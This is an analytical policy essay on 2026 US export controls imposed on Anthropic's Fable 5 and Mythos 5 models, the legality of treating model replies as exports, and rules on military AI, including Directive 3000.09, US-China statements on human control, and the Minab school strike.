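On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5's main safeguard as a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

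Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of these safeguards, and their report reached the government. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the conflicting accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He said the weakness amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the weakness had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

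At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. That evening, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to its competitors would stop nearly all new releases.

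On 26 June, Lutnick's second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exception also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5, the public version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline.

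Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day. The withdrawal letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that the detailed terms of these commitments are secret. Commerce "reserves the right" to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter sets no criteria for doing so and provides no hearing or appeal.

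Most of the public evidence suggests the danger was smaller than Sacks claimed. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found they could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. But Anthropic chose and ran the model tests itself, and the government never published its own evidence. The weakness was also serious enough that Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed with Anthropic that both were extremely strong.

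Some commentators suspected that Commerce had another motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce did not explain why it had singled out the company.

### Whether a model's reply is an export

BIS usually creates a licence requirement by publishing a rule. It can instead privately tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that certain transactions now need a licence. Officials had often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was the first about a running AI model.

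Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The first allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows BIS to require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in listed countries such as China and Russia. The second ground is a poor fit for an order that also covered people with no apparent link to those services, such as Canadian accountants.

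Both grounds apply only if there is an export, which under US law doesn't require a shipment abroad. An American company that gives controlled blueprints to a Chinese engineer in California has made a "deemed export" to China, because it has released the technology to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses whether answering a prompt also counts as a release.

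Suppose an engineer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a program. The model runs in a data centre, and the engineer receives only its text reply, not its weights, design or source code. Lawyers who doubt that this is an export point to BIS's long-standing advice that using software over a network is not an export. In 2016 the bureau added that potential access alone to a technology does not count as a release. The Remote Access Security Act would also be unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote access.

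Commerce can answer that a customer who sends enough prompts does obtain some of the technology, through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing. Harvard Law Review finds this answer weak because of how the rules treat ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, but the rules do not count giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's reply a release of technology.

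Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument, based on export law's definition of technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A reply that tells someone how to build a controlled cyberattack tool could itself be technology, and the model clearly releases it to the user. But this would justify controlling only some replies, and the letter covered the models as a whole without naming any controlled item that they help to build. To justify a ban on all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate dangerous replies from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

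Commerce would have had a stronger legal case for controlling the model weights, which are the technology itself. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled them, but the administration had dropped it. A control on weights alone would also not have restricted customers' access to the models, because customers never receive the weights. It would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including researchers who might have been fixing the problem.

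Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left little for a court to block. The November 2026 rule on remote access did not settle the question either, because BIS based it on shipments and transfers of chips.

### The missing interagency review

When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application along with Commerce. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that no such review had preceded the letter to Anthropic, and that the law did not require one for an "is informed" letter (S&P Global, 2026). After press reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the decision. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said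 that another part of Commerce assesses the risks of AI models.

Kessler's answer covers only one of the two legal grounds. In a letter on 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether Commerce followed the interagency and public notice process that the law requires for identifying an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). If Commerce relied on its power over emerging technologies, it needs a reason for skipping that process other than the ordinary practice for "is informed" letters.

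A review might also have improved the order, because specialists from other departments could have asked why a ban meant for foreign intelligence services covered every foreigner, or whether Anthropic could tell its users apart. But officials who believed that a cyberweapon was on public sale had a reason to act the same day rather than wait for a review. That would justify an emergency order followed by a quick review, but Commerce did not promise to hold one afterwards.

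### The executive order on early access

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an order that appeared to rule out licences for AI models. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes the order as a scaled-back version of a draft he rejected in May, a few hours before he was due to sign it.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop secret tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials help choose. The order states that these provisions do not authorise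 a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed one through this order anyway, because the order cites no law that would allow it.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government created a licensing system all the same. He bases this on the sequence of events. Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline on 12 June. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model widely. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many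 Open Questions* that the public still did not know which models the framework covered.

OpenAI could legally have refused, and the order still disclaims any licensing requirement. But Kessler strongly supported Conner's argument at the July hearing. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers now knew the bureau could restrict the spread of their models if they stayed outside the framework. Developers that expect a shutdown if they refuse have little choice but to cooperate.

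The arrangement lacks published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal, which help make a licensing system tolerable to the companies under it. The judges in the Bernstein case objected to the encryption licences for similar reasons. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller improvement, which is that BIS could publish the technical features that make a model a concern, as it does for chips, so that developers would know in advance whether their models need a licence.

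### Published code, hosted models and open weights

A hosted model runs on servers that its developer owns or rents, and customers reach it over a network. The developer can refuse a single request or switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did when it disabled Fable 5. This makes a hosted model far easier to control than encryption software was. When prosecutors investigated Zimmermann, stopping him would not have removed the copies of PGP already on computers in Europe.

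Hosting also makes rules on use easier to enforce. With Clipper, the government tried to give a third party access to private conversations. A hosted model needs no such chip, because every request already passes through the company's systems. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to look for misuse. It can therefore detect a breach as it happens, which a licensing office cannot do with a chip in Shanghai. Reddie warns that this turns private companies into gatekeepers who must judge their customers' intentions, and that their commercial interests may differ from the public's. Customers also have to accept the kind of surveillance that made Clipper unpopular.

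The power to switch off a model for the whole world weakens American influence. Businesses in allied countries lost Fable 5 without warning, and the French president said that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though European countries were American allies. A foreign company worried about losing access to an American model can find a substitute much faster by downloading an open-weight one.

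Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run, resemble the encryption code of the 1990s. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that developers cannot recall a published model and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. A licence requirement for foreign users would be pointless after publication, because the developer no longer knows who they are. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still help if officials apply them at the right chokepoints.

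Controls on hardware could restrict who runs a large model, since it needs far more hardware than PGP did. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 5,600 gigabytes, or the memory of forty H200s. A home computer can't hold that much, but forty is a small fraction of the 758 H200s that a Chinese company may rent abroad without triggering the November rule. Chip controls can limit how many copies of such a model a country runs, but they can't stop a well-funded hacking group from running one.

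Open-weight models are also still weaker than the best hosted ones, whereas foreign encryption in 1999 was often as good as American. British and American government researchers tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on a simulated attack against a company's network. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American hosted models succeeded six or seven times. On a set of 41 software flaws, the best hosted models achieved the most serious kind of break-in about twenty times and Kimi K3 never did. The researchers had disabled the hosted models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. Switching off a leading American model therefore denies attackers some capability, though probably only for the months it takes open-weight models to catch up.

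American developers who publish weights could invoke the First Amendment, as Bernstein did. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court decisions have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating published weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech at all. Bernstein argued that people read source code to learn how a method works. That argument is weaker for weights because nobody can learn much by reading trillions of numbers, although researchers do exchange and study them.

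The government can do little about an American open-weight model once it is published, so early access is more useful for these models than for hosted ones. The June order cannot make a Chinese developer take part, and the export controls China proposed in October exempt technology that is already public.

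## Rules on military uses of AI

Some rules limit how armed forces use AI systems but not which ones they buy or build. The United States has adopted such rules for its own weapons, persuaded dozens of other governments to endorse similar ones, and begun to discuss others with China. Anthropic tried to keep limits on use in its contract with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

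### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since November 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive's main rule is that a weapon's design must let the people who command and operate it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department does not define "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. For example, a commander might send a drone to attack tanks in a stretch of desert for one hour, knowing that only enemy tanks are there. The drone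 would pick out each tank by itself, but the commander may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the place, time and type of target.

Other requirements are more specific. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or prompt the operator for instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it.

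Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. They check, among other things, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that its design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. Many other systems do not need this review.

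| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator picked | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while the crew can stop it | No | Supervised defence against objects |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Yes | The operator chose a type of target, not particular tanks |
| The same drone with an operator who can call it off | Yes | Supervision exempts only defensive systems |
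| Program that attacks enemy computers on its own | No | The directive excludes cyber capabilities |
| Separate software that recommends targets to officers | No | The directive excludes systems that are not weapons |

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress included a provision on notification of these waivers in the defence act for 2026, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The department's 2023 revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits.

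### The rewrite ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle.

The order, published as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives some idea of what the administration wants. It tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping military AI reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action. An operator could meet that definition by stopping a weapon after it had begun to attack the wrong targets. If the new directive relied on this definition, the department could require less human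 judgement before an attack than it did in 2023. But the memorandum keeps commanders accountable for how their forces use AI, and it doesn't tell the department to drop the requirement for human judgement.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary could trick a badly tested American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, in the hope that the ally would then close its bases or airspace to American forces.

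Meanwhile, the department was preparing to use autonomous weapons more widely. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### The 2023 declaration and American opposition to global rules

In February 2023 the State Department proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and it published the final version that November. Governments that endorse it agree that they should, among other things:

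- review whether military AI complies with international law
- have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons
- train users to understand a system's limits and not to trust it too readily
- give each system well-defined uses and test it for them
- be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

These measures closely resemble the Defense Department's own rules, so the United States had to change little to follow them. The declaration was an attempt to get other armed forces to adopt American practice, which makes it an example of a rule-setting strategy. By late 2024, 58 governments had endorsed it, including most NATO members, Japan, South Korea, Israel and Ukraine, but China, Russia and India had not.

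The declaration, like the 2016 declaration on armed drones, has no legal force. It provides for no inspections and does not require governments to report what they have done. The February draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

The Trump administration does not appear to have withdrawn from the declaration, but it has turned against international rules for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally. That November the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, after supporting a similar one in 2023. At a conference on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed voluntary principles, but the United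 States and China did not.

American officials argue that global rules would slow innovation and give too much power to international bureaucracies. A military could also fall behind if it obeyed a rule that its rivals secretly broke. This risk is a good reason to be wary of a binding ban, but a weaker reason to refuse voluntary principles, since a government can endorse those without giving up any weapon.

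International talks also have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China proposed banning only "unacceptable" ones, and its definition covered only weapons that nobody could stop once they had started. Almost all real weapons would fall outside that ban, including the drone in the table that searches for tanks.

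### From the Lima statement to Shenzhen

The United States and China have made more progress on a much narrower subject, the role of AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima, and the White House announced that both leaders saw a "need to maintain human control" over any such decision. Renshaw and Hunnicutt give this wording in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* and add that China's foreign ministry did not immediately comment. According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, China had reportedly resisted any talks on nuclear arms for months before the meeting.

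Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, told reporters that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to The Edge Singapore. He called human control "a good place to start". The statement therefore confirmed a restraint that both sides already had their own reasons to keep.

The Biden administration had put the same restraint into its own policy a month earlier, in guidance that accompanied a memorandum known as NSM-25. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded both. The rescission probably changed little on this point, because Congress had already made human control over nuclear decisions American policy in the defence act for 2025.

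After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House added that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

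The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention military decisions or present Xi's statement as an agreement between the two leaders.

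The claim of a military agreement comes from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who described it on television the next day. AsiaOne quotes two versions. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would break the first rule, but it would probably comply with the second if a general had ordered the offensive. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

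The Commerce Department had announced its controls on renting chips abroad on 16 November, three days before the meeting. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the understanding. Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety, but China's publicly known offers were so general that the talks were a poor test of whether denying a rival chips makes it less willing to accept limits.

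### The strike on a school in Minab

The American and Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 showed that a rule on human involvement can guarantee little. Maven, an AI-enabled system made by the software company Palantir, gathers satellite images and other intelligence and helps officers find and choose targets. It helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war hit a school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children.

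Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had reportedly once been part of the compound. If the officers who gave approval were looking at an old record that showed a military building, they could not have caught the mistake unless someone compared the record with newer images.

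A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer because many people can work at once. CSET found in 2024 that an Army unit using Maven needed about 20 people for targeting work that had taken more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Working around the clock, 20 people could have spent 29 minutes on each target, and 2,000 people could have spent two days. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets long before the war. The pace therefore doesn't prove that anyone approved the Minab strike carelessly, but a military that uses AI to reduce staff has fewer people to notice an error.

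Human involvement ensured that someone in the chain of command was responsible for the decision, but not that this person had accurate information or the time and inclination to question it. The strike would also have complied with both of Bessent's versions of the Shenzhen rule if officers approved it. Directive 3000.09 would not have required a senior review of Maven if Maven only recommends targets. CSIS wants to close this gap by treating the software that links sensors, analysis and weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

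The Defense Department had not released its findings by 26 November, so the public does not know whether Maven recommended the school as a target, who approved the strike or what warnings they had received. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company could be right even if Maven did recommend the school, because software can process a false record exactly as intended. The government holds most of the evidence that would settle the question.

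Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. If he did not know, Anthropic could not tell how the military had used its model.

### The dispute over Anthropic's contract

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The company's terms barred the military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to change its contract. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the department's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

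On 27 February, the day before the war began, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to replace them. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage.

The department argued that it had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared, and that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should determine how the military fights. That is a serious argument, since voters cannot remove a company's executives. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that the law did not yet account for what AI could do in surveillance. It could also add that Directive 3000.09 is only a policy, which the department can change. Three months later, President Trump ordered the directive rewritten,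 which made that concern more reasonable.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an autonomous weapon, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes how the directive's definitions became part of the dispute. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The language it published forbids its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or department policy requires human control. The ban therefore depends on that policy, although OpenAI argued that the 2023 directive's standards would still apply under the contract even if the department later changed them.

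In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, finding that the government was probably punishing the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation under another law while it considered the case. Neither ruling was final, and it is unclear how much of the designation still applies.

Government policy has since moved further from Anthropic's position. The June memorandum requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or change it without permission. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. In May, the Defense Department announced agreements with eight other AI companies to put their systems on its classified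 networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Under this policy, a supplier can still ask for limits on use, but it can't enforce them by switching off the model. Anthropic told the court that it already could not switch off the copies of Claude on the military's classified systems or see what users typed into them. It would have had to learn of a breach of its limits from the department, an insider or the press.

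### Detecting a breach

People inside the Defense Department could most easily detect breaches of Directive 3000.09. Officials keep test reports, approvals and records of attacks, and investigators can question the officers involved. Outsiders see very little of this because much of it is secret. Congress can demand reports but depends on the department to describe its own conduct accurately. Within days of the Minab strike, the public knew that a school had been hit, but nine months later it still had no official account of how the decision was made.

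Detecting a breach by another country is much harder. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can differ from one that does not only by a single software setting. Satellites cannot photograph that setting, and wreckage may not reveal it. Vaynman and Volpe recommended rules on behaviour because other states can see what a weapon does, but they cannot see whether an officer approved the attack.

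Jamming might help an observer tell whether a drone is autonomous or semi-autonomous. If a group of drones keeps finding new targets after an army cuts its radio link, no distant operator can be approving each attack. But a semi-autonomous weapon can also finish an attack without a radio link if a person chose the target before launch. The observer would have to work out when the target was chosen, which would be difficult in the middle of a battle.

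To prove its compliance, a government could keep tamper-resistant logs of who approved each attack. But showing the logs to a rival would reveal how the government finds targets and how quickly its officers decide. The logs might also be of little use as proof, since they would record that an officer approved an attack but not whether the officer had looked at the evidence.

### What rules can do without detection

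The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when a government wants to break a rule and nobody can check whether it complies. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. Western governments suspected this but learned much of the programme's extent only after a Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

An unverified rule is more likely to hold when breaking it brings little advantage. Neither the United States nor China has much to gain from letting an AI system decide to start a nuclear war, so each can believe that the other will keep humans in control of that decision. Removing human control brings more advantage with conventional weapons. A drone that can choose its own targets keeps working when the enemy jams its radio, and an air defence system that waits for approval may fire too late. Armies therefore have a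 strong reason to remove humans from these decisions and to suspect that their enemies have done so.

A government's rule for its own forces can work without outside inspection because the government has authority over them. Engineers design weapons to meet the directive, officers learn it in training, and a programme manager who ignores it may not get permission to field a weapon. This works only if leaders want the rule enforced. They can also waive or rewrite it, and the other countries that endorsed the 2023 declaration could not stop them.

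The incident channel agreed in September could be useful even if neither country can check the other's weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 to prevent dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, and their navies met every year to discuss complaints. Commanders in those encounters could see what the other ship had done. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship, Beijing could use the new channel to explain that the software had malfunctioned, and perhaps prevent retaliation, but it could give the same explanation for a deliberate attack. American officials would want to see the drone's records to judge whether the explanation was true, and Beijing would have to weigh being believed against showing a rival how the weapon worked.
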